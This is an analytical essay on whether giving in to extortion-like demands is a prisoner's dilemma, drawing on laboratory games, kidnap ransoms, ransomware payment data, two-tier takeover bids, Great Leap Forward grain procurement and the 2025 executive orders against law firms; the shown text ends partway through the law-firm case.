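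According to Boone and colleagues, *An experimental study of exclusive contracts* (Smith, 2011) found that a seller who has to make equal offers is more likely to keep the rival out when fewer buyers have to sign. A seller who needs few signatures can succeed even if most buyers refuse, so each buyer has to trust more of the others to refuse.

### A sovereign and two subjects

The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled a sovereign who can take wealth from two groups of subjects and fails only if both challenge him. He can try to take from both groups, or take from one and share the proceeds with the other. Challenging the sovereign counts as refusal and acquiescing as submission.

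Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui turned this model into a laboratory game for one leader and two responders. If the leader takes nothing and the responders do nothing, the leader gets 6 and each responder gets 8. If he takes from both and they submit, he gets 12 and they get 2 each. If both refuse, he gets 0 and they get 7 each. A responder who refuses alone gets 1.

When the leader takes from both responders, they face an easy stag hunt. Submitting pays 2, while refusing pays 7 if the other also refuses and 1 if not, so refusing is better if the chance that the other refuses is more than one in six. The table gives the payoffs when the leader takes from only one responder, with the leader's first in each cell, then the victim's, then the beneficiary's.

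| | Beneficiary submits | Beneficiary refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim submits** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 2, 8 |
| **Victim refuses** | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

Submission is the dominant strategy for the beneficiary, who gets 9 from it whatever the victim does. The victim would refuse if she had support, but she can't expect any from a beneficiary who cares only about money. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the beneficiary, like one of La Boétie's favourites, is better off when both submit than when both refuse.

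But the responders are in a prisoner's dilemma if they have to choose a policy before they know which of them the leader will take from. Suppose he always takes from one of them, each is equally likely to be the victim, and a victim refuses only if she knows that the other would support her. If both choose to support the victim, each gets 7. If neither does, each gets 9 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 5.5. If only one does, she averages 4.5 and the other averages 8. Each therefore does better by withholding support, whatever the other does, but both do worse when neither gives support than when both do.

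Weingast thought that repetition could solve this problem. If anyone submits, the responders stop refusing and the leader takes from both of them from then on. The beneficiary gains 2 by submitting today but then gets 2 instead of 8 in every later round. With these payoffs, the threat deters her if the discount factor is above 1/4.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested the effects of repetition and communication, separately and together. Their data come from 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. Most earned US$25 to US$40 at Purdue or A$30 to A$60 at Monash, for about fifty rounds. The instructions did not mention leaders, victims or resistance. Students chose an "earnings square" and then X or Y.

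In some sessions, the students changed partners after every round. In others, they stayed in the same group for eight or fifty rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In the sessions with communication, the responders saw the leader's choice and could then privately tell each other whether they intended to refuse. The table leaves out the first twenty rounds and gives joint refusals as a percentage of the leader's attempts to take from one responder.

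| Groups | Leader takes: no messages | Leader takes: messages | Joint refusal: no messages | Joint refusal: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Same group for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same group until the die ends it | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

The leaders had good reason to keep taking. Taking from one responder pays 8 unless both refuse, and taking nothing pays 6, so a leader who cares about money should take as long as the chance of joint refusal is below 25 per cent. The average chance of joint refusal was above 25 per cent only in the groups that had messages and an uncertain end.

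Repetition alone helped much less than Weingast's analysis might suggest. In the groups that ended with a die roll, each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another, far above the required 1/4. Yet without messages, leaders still took from someone in 88 per cent of rounds. The rate was not significantly different in groups that knew which round would be the last. Cooperation can survive a known ending in this game because the last round has more than one equilibrium, and the players can use the better one as a reward.

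Cason and Mui explain the weak effect of repetition by the fact that the leader also remembers earlier rounds and can make a beneficiary who refuses the next victim. In nine of the eight-round games where the leader took from responders in at least six rounds, only the beneficiary refused in the first round. The leader then targeted her in eight of those nine games. When both responders refused in the first round, the leader targeted the former beneficiary in ten of thirteen games.

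Cason and Mui tested this explanation by shuffling the responders' labels every round, so that the leader could not tell who had refused. Beneficiaries then refused 30 per cent of the time, up from 13, and joint refusal rose from 8 to 25 per cent. Only the leader lost information, since the responders could still learn from each other's behaviour as before. This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that fear of being singled out keeps people from refusing, even when the punishment is only a few points.

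### What talking changes

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that leaders were less likely to take from responders who could communicate with each other. In a game with new partners every round, leaders took nothing 7 per cent of the time when responders could not communicate, and between 25 and 37 per cent of the time when they could, depending on whether they did so before or after the leader's decision. If everyone cared only about money, messages should have had no effect, because a beneficiary who promised to refuse would break the promise. Responders sent different messages when the leader could see them, and leaders used those messages to choose a target.

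In the 2012 paper, when people had new partners every round, victims said that they would refuse in about three quarters of cases and beneficiaries in about a third. When only the victim promised to refuse, both refused 1 per cent of the time. When both promised, both refused 48 per cent of the time, and 64 to 70 per cent of the time in groups that stayed together. The victim's promise meant little because the victim had an obvious interest in refusing. The beneficiary's promise was informative because some people prefer to see the leader fail, and the victim needed to know whether the beneficiary was one of them.

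Cason and Mui call such people "social preference" types. For someone who dislikes the leader's gains enough, the game in the table becomes a stag hunt, where a message can help players coordinate on resisting. This explains why communication worked even though submission was the beneficiary's dominant strategy in monetary terms. The effect should therefore depend on how many people are willing to give up money to help a stranger, and the experiments cannot show how common they are outside universities.

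*Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) compared fixed messages with free-form ones and found that joint refusal rose from 15 per cent with fixed messages to 58 per cent with free-form ones. The gain came more from being able to write freely than from having several chances to state an intention. Victims joined the conversation sooner and more vigorously than beneficiaries, who more often proposed to submit. At a joint refusal rate of 58 per cent, a leader who takes from one responder can expect only 3.4, compared with 6 if he leaves both alone.

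Sessions varied widely around these averages. When messages were allowed and groups of three stayed fixed for fifty rounds, joint refusal ranged from 0 per cent in one session of nine people to 89 per cent in another. Each condition had six or eight sessions, and some differences were only marginally significant, so the ranking of the conditions is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Decision-makers in real disputes are often firms or committees, not individuals. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015) reports an experiment in which every decision-maker was a group. Group leaders took from one responder as often as individual leaders did, and group responders refused as often as individual responders did. Communication again helped to deter leaders.

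### Demands for money

The game that looks most like extortion produced the least evidence of a collective dilemma. In *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests*, Andrighetto and Grieco (2020) put 171 students in Rome into groups of one extorter and two victims for ten rounds. The victims earned tokens by answering quiz questions. The extorter then demanded a share from each victim, who decided how much to hand over. To punish a victim, the extorter could pay 10 tokens per question to remove up to three questions from the victim's next round. Each lost question cost the victim about 30 tokens. The students took home between €2 and €19.

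Extorters asked for between 32 and 48 per cent of their victims' earnings, depending on the version of the game. Victims handed over about a third of what the extorter demanded, and extorters punished them less than 30 per cent of the time. Purely self-interested players would have paid nothing, because everyone knew which round was the last and the extorter could not punish anyone after it. In that round, the share that victims paid fell to 17.5 per cent.

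In one version, each victim learned how much the other had paid in the previous round. Victims paid 47 per cent of the demand if the other had paid at least 30 per cent, and 23 per cent if the other had paid less. Andrighetto and Grieco conclude that victims conform to one another, and that in this version conformity matters more than punishment. But both victims faced the same extorter, so something about the extorter could also have made their payments rise and fall together. The comparison rests on only 45 students, 30 of them victims.

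The average was 33 per cent with or without the information. The two victims had no strategic reason to copy each other, because one victim's payment did not harm the other or reduce the extorter's power to punish. This means the game is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. If people copy each other even in this game, a street where everyone pays may stay that way partly out of habit, and a few visible refusals could spread further than we would expect from the payoffs alone.

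Andrighetto and Grieco also describe an earlier extortion game played in pairs. In that game too, a player who cared only about money had no reason to punish, but students punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of their victims paid.

The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, led by Manfred Milinski and Stefania Innocenti, in which six players could each pay into a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund missed its target, there was a high chance that everyone would lose the money they had left. Some players paid very little, relying on the others' fear of losing everything, and often ended up with far more money than those who covered the gap. In this and other studies, such players make up about 40 per cent of participants.

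No one makes a demand in this game, so it doesn't test submission. It is relevant to pledges that take effect before everyone has signed, because each of the ten shopkeepers would rather be the one who stays out. The results suggest that many people would try to stay out.

### Small stakes and no fear

Each decision involved little money. In the Copenhagen experiment, a buyer's loss of 335 points was worth 6.70 Danish kroner, or less than one euro, and the second buyers who turned down 346 points gave up a few cents. People may be less willing to act on principle when it costs them a month's income, so the experiments probably overstate how often a well-paid beneficiary would refuse.

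The students also could not be ruined, because they risked only money that the experimenters had given them or that they had earned during the session. In the game based on Weingast's model, a responder who refused alone ended the round with 1 instead of 2. Refusing made sense if she was at least 17 per cent sure that the other responder would refuse too, whereas a shopkeeper facing a tribute of 4 would need to be 80 per cent sure. If students often fail to refuse together when so little trust is enough, frightened people facing a real extortionist may fail more often.

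Other features of the laboratory make refusal harder than it might be in life. The players were anonymous and the instructions used neutral words, so students had less reason to see taking from another player as an outrage. *Banding together to avoid exploitation* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2024) links collective moral opposition among followers to dominant leaders, but not to leaders who rely on prestige. The victims also could not punish each other for submitting, as shopkeepers on a real street or members of a trade association might. But social pressure could also favour submission, since Andrighetto and Grieco mention anecdotal evidence that in some areas neighbours ostracise people who refuse to pay.

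The people making the demands were students too. In Rome, those who volunteered to be the extorter demanded slightly less (32 per cent) than those the computer chose at random (36 per cent). Professional extortionists are unlikely to be so restrained, and they also have a reputation to protect with victims elsewhere.

The beneficiary in Cason and Mui's game could see all the payoffs, and keeping quiet was the safer choice because leaders tended to turn on beneficiaries who refused. By contrast, the bystander whom Che and colleagues describe doesn't know whether the attacker wants anything from her, and keeping quiet may expose her to attack. An experiment would have to hide the attacker's intentions to test whether people draw the right conclusion from an attack on someone else.

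These experiments also leave out the contest for favour. Two students could play the courtiers, and their behaviour would be easier to interpret than that of students playing an extorter's victims, because fear plays no part in the courtiers' contest and the laboratory would not have to reproduce it.

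## Historical and statistical records of ransoms, takeovers and loyalty contests

The students in these experiments risked a few euros. Shareholders, hacked companies, families of kidnapped people and Chinese officials under Mao Zedong have faced similar choices with far more to lose, and records of many of their decisions survive. But nobody controlled the conditions as an experimenter does when letting some buyers talk and keeping others silent. For example, nobody has assigned countries at random to pay or refuse ransoms.

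A prisoner's dilemma requires that giving in is each agent's dominant strategy and that all of them end up worse off than if all had refused. The second condition is harder to check because cases in which everyone refused are rare.

### Ransoms for hostages

A family whose relative has been kidnapped usually does better to pay, whatever other families do. Paying harms others later if the ransom funds or encourages more kidnappings.

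Some early cases described in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) fit this pattern. In September 1969, guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to get him back. After two more kidnappings in 1970, it released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. In Argentina, where companies paid to free their executives, demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentina's could raise that much from one kidnapping.

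But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to make concessions. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries, and Jenkins credits the often brutal suppression of the kidnapping groups rather than any policy on ransoms.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to measure how concessions affect later kidnappings. They sorted countries into three groups by how often they gave in, and counted the kidnappings of each group's citizens by month. Their model allows for shifts in the underlying rate of kidnapping at certain dates, and estimates how much kidnappers' past successes in negotiation raise the later rate. They found that these successes led to between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26 and 57 per cent more in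 1978–2013.

In an earlier paper, *Hostage taking* (2009), two of the same economists, Brandt and Sandler, compared the effects of past concessions, violent endings and deaths on later kidnappings, and found that concessions had the strongest effect. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, give an estimate of two to three further abductions for each concession.

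These estimates could attribute to ransoms some effects of disorder. When a state collapses, armed groups can take more hostages and also bargain harder, so concessions and kidnappings would rise together even if neither caused the other. Secret payments also make the estimates less reliable. Kidnappers won some concession in about 11 per cent of the cases involving Americans between 2001 and 2013, although the United States officially makes no concessions. The figure was about 24 per cent for ten countries with a reputation for paying, so the policies differed less in practice than in reputation.

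New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 225 American hostages since 2001, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British, and finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are kidnapped. Jenkins agrees, pointing out that there are more Americans in many dangerous places and that kidnappers often take whoever is within reach. Some kidnappers also want publicity, or a shield against air strikes, and can get these without a ransom.

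This comparison cannot show whether ransoms cause kidnappings, because the harm may not fall on the country that pays. If kidnappers don't choose victims by nationality, a French ransom that buys a group more vehicles and guards puts Americans and Italians in more danger too. Kidnappings could then double without any difference between countries. A prisoner's dilemma among governments would look like this, since each government that pays gets its own hostage back and all of them share the added danger. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, whose 2015 study Jenkins discusses, found little sign that groups target particular nationalities, but accepted that ransoms might encourage groups to expand in general.

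The people at risk might still be better off if everyone paid. In New America's data, as Jenkins reports them, jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union but only one in four Americans. Suppose 100 people become hostages when governments refuse to pay, and 75 of them never come home. If paying raised the number of hostages by 87 per cent, the top of Brandt and colleagues' estimated range, there would be 187 hostages and about 37 would not come home. Kidnappings would have to rise to more than 3.75 times their former level before more hostages failed to come home under paying than under refusing.

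This rough calculation probably makes paying look better than it is. Jihadist groups may kill more American hostages because they hate the United States, and if so, ransoms would save fewer of them. The calculation also ignores the suffering of hostages who come home and the people whom the group kills with weapons the ransom bought. These deaths may be the strongest reason to refuse, but most of the victims have no part in deciding whether to pay.

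Jenkins thinks the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, though he admits to being "on soft ground". He also thinks the surest way to reduce kidnapping is to catch the kidnappers. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups in the period they studied.

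### Italy's freeze on family assets

Italy tried to stop families from paying ransoms. A law of March 1991 required magistrates to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and their close relatives, which had previously been at their discretion. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (the Calabrian mafia), built a database of Italian kidnappings to find out why they ended. Kidnappings fell from about 46 a year in 1974 to 1984 to about 10 a year in 1985 to 1994. Most of the fall came before the law, which Barbieri and Mete conclude "in itself explains little".

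Barbieri and Mete give more weight to politics and policing. Kidnappings had become an embarrassment to a weak government that feared losing votes, and the police and army grew more aggressive. At Luino in 1990, armed officers killed four men who were about to carry out a kidnapping. The drugs trade had also become a safer way to make money. They think it highly likely that ransom payments continued after 1991, and that state agencies used intermediaries and secret funds.

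Kidnappers released the Italian businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini in 1998, after holding him for 237 days and cutting off part of both his ears. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reported that they got five billion lire, half of what they had demanded, although ransoms were illegal. During his captivity, a senator proposed making ransoms legal again. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* described the state's position since 1991 as sacrificing the kidnapped individual for the greater good of society.

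Even a family that pays may not get its relative back. When kidnappers took Cesare Casella in 1988, his family paid one billion lire, which the kidnappers called a first instalment. Casella was a captive for two years before he escaped. Each family has less reason to pay if paying works only some of the time, but many still pay.

Detotto and colleagues studied the length of 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the victim survived. They first found no significant effect from the law freezing families' assets. After they allowed for a long-term rise in the length of kidnappings, they found that a kidnapping under the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day. They think the law led some families to settle within days, before the authorities could act, and made other kidnappings last longer because the family needed more time to find money in secret.

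This is weak evidence because only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings took place under the law, and the law gives families who want to pay a new reason not to report the crime. The paper also claims that the law made very short kidnappings more common, but the effect it prints has 47 zeros after the decimal point. A later review, *Ransom Kidnapping* (Detotto, 2015), concluded that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces kidnapping, but may also change how long victims are held and how many of them die.

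### What ransomware payments buy

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers and encrypt its data, or steal the data and threaten to publish it. Ransomware payments are easier to study than kidnap ransoms because victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, which researchers can often trace.

A payment can harm later victims in three ways. It gives the gang money for new tools, shows the gang which kinds of victim pay, and attracts new criminals to the business. The gang CL0P is an example of the first. In 2021, it used a previously unknown flaw in Accellion's file-transfer software to steal data from more than 100 organisations. *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware, estimates that close to 25 per cent of them paid and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars.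 It adds that the means of exploiting the flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. One or two payments would therefore have been enough to buy the means of exploiting another flaw. CL0P has run four more campaigns of the same kind, although nobody outside the gang can trace which victim's money paid for which attack.

Estimates of how many ransomware victims pay range from about a fifth to about a half. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis compares the payments it can trace with the attacks that gangs claim. Coveware and the security company GuidePoint each report on their own clients. GuidePoint's figures appear in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026). The security company Sophos (2026) commissioned a survey of 2,158 people in 17 countries whose organisations had suffered an attack in the previous year.

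| Who is counted | Period | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Victims in Chainalysis's data | 2024 | 63% |
| Victims in Chainalysis's data | 2025 | 28 or 29% |
| Coveware's clients | July to September 2025 | 23% |
| GuidePoint's clients | July to September 2026 | 21% |
| Sophos respondents with encrypted data | Year to early 2026 | 48% |

The Sophos figure is close to its four-year average, while the other sources show a steep fall. Part of the difference is that Sophos counts only victims whose data was encrypted. These organisations may be unable to work until they recover their files, whereas those threatened only with publication can carry on. Clients of Coveware and GuidePoint also have professional advisers. Victims paid in 19 per cent of Coveware's cases of data theft alone in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment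 rates reach historic lows*. By the second quarter of 2026 that rate had fallen to 15 per cent, and the overall rate was at a record low, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

Total payments have fallen much less, if at all. Chainalysis traced about $820 million for 2025, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports as a fall from 2024. But The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the 2024 total was only $813 million when Chainalysis first published it, and grew to $892 million as the company identified more payments. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to grow in the same way, to about $900 million. If its payment rates are right, about 30 per cent fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024, so those who paid must have paid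 much more on average.

GuidePoint's cases show why ransomware gangs keep attacking. In the third quarter of 2025, half of its clients paid an average of $240,000, or about $120,000 per case. A year later, six of 29 clients paid an average of $321,000, or about $66,000 per case. The sample is tiny and consists mostly of severe attacks. Still, a gang that spends less than $66,000 on an attack like these would make money even though four in five victims refuse to pay. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that gangs named a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, according to the security company Check Point.

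Refusing to pay ransomware gangs is like Schelling's whaling quota because its success depends on how many don't take part. Victims who refuse are still attacked, because the minority who pay keep the attacks profitable.

The fall in payments doesn't mean that victims have learned to cooperate, because paying has also become less useful to the victim who pays. When police took down the gang LockBit in 2024, they found data that it had promised victims it would delete. In June 2026, criminals stole customer records from the software company Klue, and somebody reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a second gang turned out to have samples of the data. Coveware says that victims increasingly take such outcomes into account. A company that refuses for this reason is acting in its own interest and doesn't need to trust other victims to refuse too.

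In the second quarter of 2026, the median ransom paid by Coveware's clients was $150,000 but the average was $1.88 million, largely because some law firms paid large sums to a gang called Silent Ransom to keep their clients' files private. In October, Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warned that several gangs were pursuing senior partners at law firms, and forecast that the campaign would reach most of the 100 highest-earning American firms. We would expect this if one firm's payment made others more attractive targets, but the campaign began before the largest payments and might have spread anyway.

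### Bans on paying ransomware gangs

In 2021 North Carolina became the first American state to forbid its agencies and local governments to pay ransomware gangs or communicate with them. Florida banned public bodies from paying in 2022. Ohio adopted a weaker rule in 2025 that allows a local government to pay only if its governing body formally approves the payment and explains why it serves the public.

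The British government announced in July 2025 that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, such as hospitals and local councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. The ban was meant to make these organisations unattractive to criminals. Other victims would have to notify the authorities before paying.

Public bodies are a sensible place to start banning ransom payments if they are unusually ready to pay. In the Sophos survey, 72 per cent of state and local government organisations paid, more than in any other sector. But the survey covers 17 countries and does not separate places with a ban from places without one, so it cannot show whether the bans work.

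The bans on ransom payments by public bodies in North Carolina and Florida would be hard to test well, because the two states have few serious attacks in any year and payments elsewhere were falling at the same time. Public bodies that break the law by paying also have good reason to hide it. Many gangs look for weak security first and identify the victim afterwards, so they may attack a county in North Carolina without knowing that it cannot pay.

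A ban on ransom payments that covers only some victims may also shift attacks to the others. Jenkins describes this in Argentina, where guerrillas turned from government officials to company executives after the government took a hard line and the companies did not. If ransomware gangs do the same, a ban on payments by public bodies would make hospitals and councils safer but expose private companies to more attacks. But if gangs cannot tell public bodies from private companies, the ban would reduce their average earnings per attack and protect the companies a little too.

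### Two-tier takeover bids

A two-tier takeover bid can put shareholders in a similar position without anyone threatening them. The bidder pays a high price for enough shares to gain control, then forces the remaining shareholders to accept a lower price.

Suppose a company's shares are worth 100 each under its present managers. A bidder offers 110 in cash for 51 per cent of the shares and announces that, once in control, it will pay only 80 for each of the rest. If shareholders offer more than 51 per cent, it buys the same proportion from each of them. If everyone offers all their shares, each shareholder gets 110 for 51 per cent of them and 80 for the other 49 per cent, an average of 95.3.

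| What one small shareholder gets per share | Bid falls short of 51% | Exactly 51% offered | All shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| **Sell, bidder buys whatever it is offered** | 110 | 110 | 95.3 |
| **Sell, bidder buys nothing unless it gets 51%** | 100 | 110 | 95.3 |

If the bidder buys whatever shares it is offered, this is a true prisoner's dilemma, because selling is a dominant strategy but everyone ends up 4.7 per share worse off than if all had refused. If the bidder buys nothing unless it reaches 51 per cent, selling is only weakly dominant, because a small shareholder gets 100 either way if the bid fails. Joint refusal is then also an equilibrium, as in the earlier version of Dal Bó's voting example.

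Each sale harms the other shareholders, whether they sell or hold on. It brings the bidder closer to control, and if too many people sell, it reduces the number of shares that each can sell at 110. The bid can succeed even when the new owner would run the company badly. If the shares would be worth only 97 under the bidder, the bidder still gains 1.7 on each one.

The low second price does not by itself prove that shareholders lose. If the bidder offers 95 for the remaining shares instead of 80, a shareholder who keeps their shares while the bid succeeds still loses by holding on. But if all of them sell, they get an average of 102.65 per share, more than the 100 they started with, so the pressure to sell moves them towards an outcome they all prefer.

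Shareholders may need some pressure to accept a good bid. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1980 that such a bid can fail because small shareholders hold out. If shares are worth 100 and a bidder who would raise their value to 120 offers 110 for all of them, each small shareholder does better to keep his shares and wait for them to reach 120. If all do this, the bid fails and the shares stay at 100. Refusal is the selfish choice here, and paying less to those who wait can solve the problem.

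In a 1987 paper subtitled *The Imprisonment of the Free-Riding Shareholder*, Robert Comment and Gregg Jarrell tested whether shareholders lost out in two-tier bids. They studied cash bids for American companies in the early 1980s and compared two-tier bids with bids that offered one price for every share. If two-tier bids had pressured shareholders into selling for too little, the average price over the two tiers should have given them a smaller gain than a single price did. Comment and Jarrell found that shareholders did about as well in both kinds of bid.

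Bidders chose which kind of bid to make, so the companies that received each kind may have differed in ways that hid a loss to shareholders. Competition may also have protected shareholders, because a rival can outbid a first bidder who offers too little. The comparison is between two ways of selling, while a prisoner's dilemma depends on what shareholders would have had if none of them had sold.

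A 1983 study by Michael Bradley, Anand Desai and E. Han Kim followed companies whose shareholders had not sold to a bidder. It found that, unless another bid arrived, the share price fell back to about where it had been before the first bid. Successful bidders usually paid well above that level, so most shareholders who sold together were probably better off than if they had all refused, unless the stock market had undervalued their company.

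Boards acted against two-tier bids before the evidence was in. When Mesa Petroleum made a two-tier bid for the oil company Unocal in 1985, Unocal's board offered to buy back shares at a higher price from every shareholder except Mesa, and the Delaware Supreme Court allowed it. Federal regulators soon banned offers that exclude one shareholder, but other defences and new state laws made two-tier bids much harder to carry out.

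### Grain and promotion in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958, Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and move its peasants into communes. Officials reported impossibly large harvests, and the state took grain from the countryside as though the reports were true. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from 16.5 to 45 million, according to a 2015 study by Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared.

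Some provinces took far more grain from their peasants than others. James Kung and Shuo Chen argued in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011) that provincial leaders' career prospects explain part of the difference. (The nomenklatura were the officials the party appointed.) Some leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were alternate members, one rank below. Alternate members could hope for promotion to full membership, which brought much greater power and privileges. Full members had less to hope for, because the next step was the Politburo, which very few people could enter.

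Kung and Chen measured how far each province's grain procurement exceeded what they considered normal, and compared provinces by their leaders' rank. Procurement was about 3 per cent higher under alternate members than under full members, which was associated with about 1.11 additional deaths per thousand people. They calculated that rank alone could explain about 17 per cent of the excess death rate. This is some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory that, in a contest between courtiers, the people with most to gain show the most deference.

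The comparison depends on a small number of provinces, and their leaders were not assigned at random. A 2014 reply by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao, *A Tragedy of the Nomenklatura?*, disputes the role of career incentives and gives more weight to political loyalty. Loyalty and ambition are hard to separate in a system that promotes people for their loyalty. There were also conspicuous exceptions to the pattern, such as Sichuan, which had one of the worst famines even though its leader, Li Jingquan, had already entered the Politburo in 1958.

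Meng, Qian and Yared explain the famine differently. They found that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, the reverse of what we would expect. They attribute this to procurement rules that took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust when the harvest was smaller than expected. If they are right, much of the disaster would have happened even if no official had been competing for promotion. Both explanations could be true, since an ambitious leader could have made a rigid system worse. But if alternate members governed more productive provinces, we could mistake the effect of the rules for the effect of ambition when comparing officials by rank.

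Officials also had reason to fear punishment. In 1959, Mao purged the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Leap, and a campaign against people with similar views followed. A provincial leader who took less grain might have given up a promotion, risked punishment, or both.

Even if Kung and Chen are right, the officials may not have been in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. Competing leaves the courtiers worse off because deference is a burden to each of them. An official who took too much grain did not go hungry, and if he cared little about the peasants, the contest did him almost no harm. It harmed the peasants, who had no part in the choice. Officials who did care, or who feared blame for the famine, could have been in a prisoner's dilemma, each preferring that all of them take less but afraid to be the only one who did.

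### How often the dilemma is genuine

None of these records establishes both that giving in paid each agent and that it left all of them worse off. Shareholders do not seem to have been left worse off by successful two-tier bids, since most probably gained by selling. Paying a ransom is usually the better choice for a hostage's family, but it is uncertain whether potential hostages would be safer if every family refused. In China's loyalty contests, the people who suffered most were not the ones competing.

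Ransomware comes closest to the dilemma. The gangs want money, so if nobody could ever pay, most of them would have no reason to attack, and nearly every potential victim would be better off. But most victims in the recent figures refuse even though others pay, so paying is not the dominant choice for them. The dilemma may be real only for the minority who cannot recover without paying or who have secrets worth millions to protect, and their payments keep the gangs in business.

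The records are also a biased sample. They include ransoms that people paid and bids that shareholders accepted, but not kidnappings that nobody attempted because a town was known never to pay. The places where joint refusal works best may therefore be the hardest to find.

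## Three cases from 2025 and 2026: law firms, universities and AI companies

Records of joint refusal are scarce, but in three recent American cases the federal government made similar demands of rival institutions, and some gave in while others refused. For each case, we can ask who faced what demand, what an institution stood to lose by refusing alone or gain by submitting alone, in what order the institutions acted, and how they fared afterwards.

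### Executive orders against law firms

In February 2025, President Trump began issuing orders against law firms whose clients or past work he disliked. According to ProPublica, the orders barred the firms' lawyers from federal buildings, ended their government contracts, revoked partners' security clearances and required government contractors to disclose whether they worked with the firms. The last measure put pressure on the firms' clients, because a company that sold to the government could protect its contracts by hiring different lawyers.

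A firm that refused alone could therefore lose a great deal before its case was over. Perkins Coie, one of the first targets, said in its lawsuit that it began to lose business "within hours". The judge who halted the order against another firm, WilmerHale, wrote that the firm's "very survival is at stake".

Paul Weiss, a New York firm with 2,500 lawyers and staff, became a target on 14 March 2025 and settled six days later. Its chairman, Brad Karp, explained the decision in an email to the firm, which Lat (2025) published in *Brad Karp's Email To Paul Weiss About Its Deal*. Karp wrote that Paul Weiss had tried to persuade other firms to support the earlier targets publicly, and had then waited for other firms to support it. Instead, it learned that some rivals were "aggressively soliciting our clients and recruiting our attorneys".

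The firm prepared a lawsuit but did not file it. Karp thought even winning would not help, because clients would still see the firm as out of favour, and some had already said they could not stay. Under the deal, Paul Weiss promised $10 million a year in free legal work for four years, for causes such as helping veterans. It already did more than $130 million of free work a year.

Within weeks, eight more firms had settled and promised a total of about $900 million of free work. Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey sued instead. All four won in the district courts, where judges held that the orders violated the Constitution.

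Later settlements cost more than the first. Paul Weiss promised $40 million while it was under an executive order. A few weeks later, four firms promised $125 million each, although they faced only an investigation of their diversity policies. Axios' *As Big Law folds to Trump, some D.C. firms are fighting* (2025) reported that as more firms gave in, Trump won bigger concessions with less leverage. A prisoner's dilemma requires this kind of spillover, in which one firm's settlement leaves other firms worse off. But the four included Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins, the two largest American firms by revenue, so the government might have asked more of them anyway.

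### Why the firms did not refuse together

Mark Herrmann, a former partner at a large firm, was disappointed in the firms that settled but argued on the website Above the Law that they had not been irrational. A firm might have a 90 per cent chance of winning in court but have to close if it lost. By settling, it would avoid a 10 per cent chance of closing. In return it would do free work, much of which it would have done anyway, and put up with bad publicity and some resignations.

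On these assumptions, a firm should settle if the cost of settling, as a share of the firm's value, is smaller than its chance of losing in court. If settling costs 4 per cent of the firm's value, the firm should settle when its chance of losing is 10 per cent, but not when it is 2 per cent.

Herrmann points out that both figures depend on what other firms do. Settling harms a firm less as more firms settle, because they share the shame and unhappy clients have fewer places to go. Fighting becomes safer as more firms fight and win. The firms could therefore be in a stag hunt.

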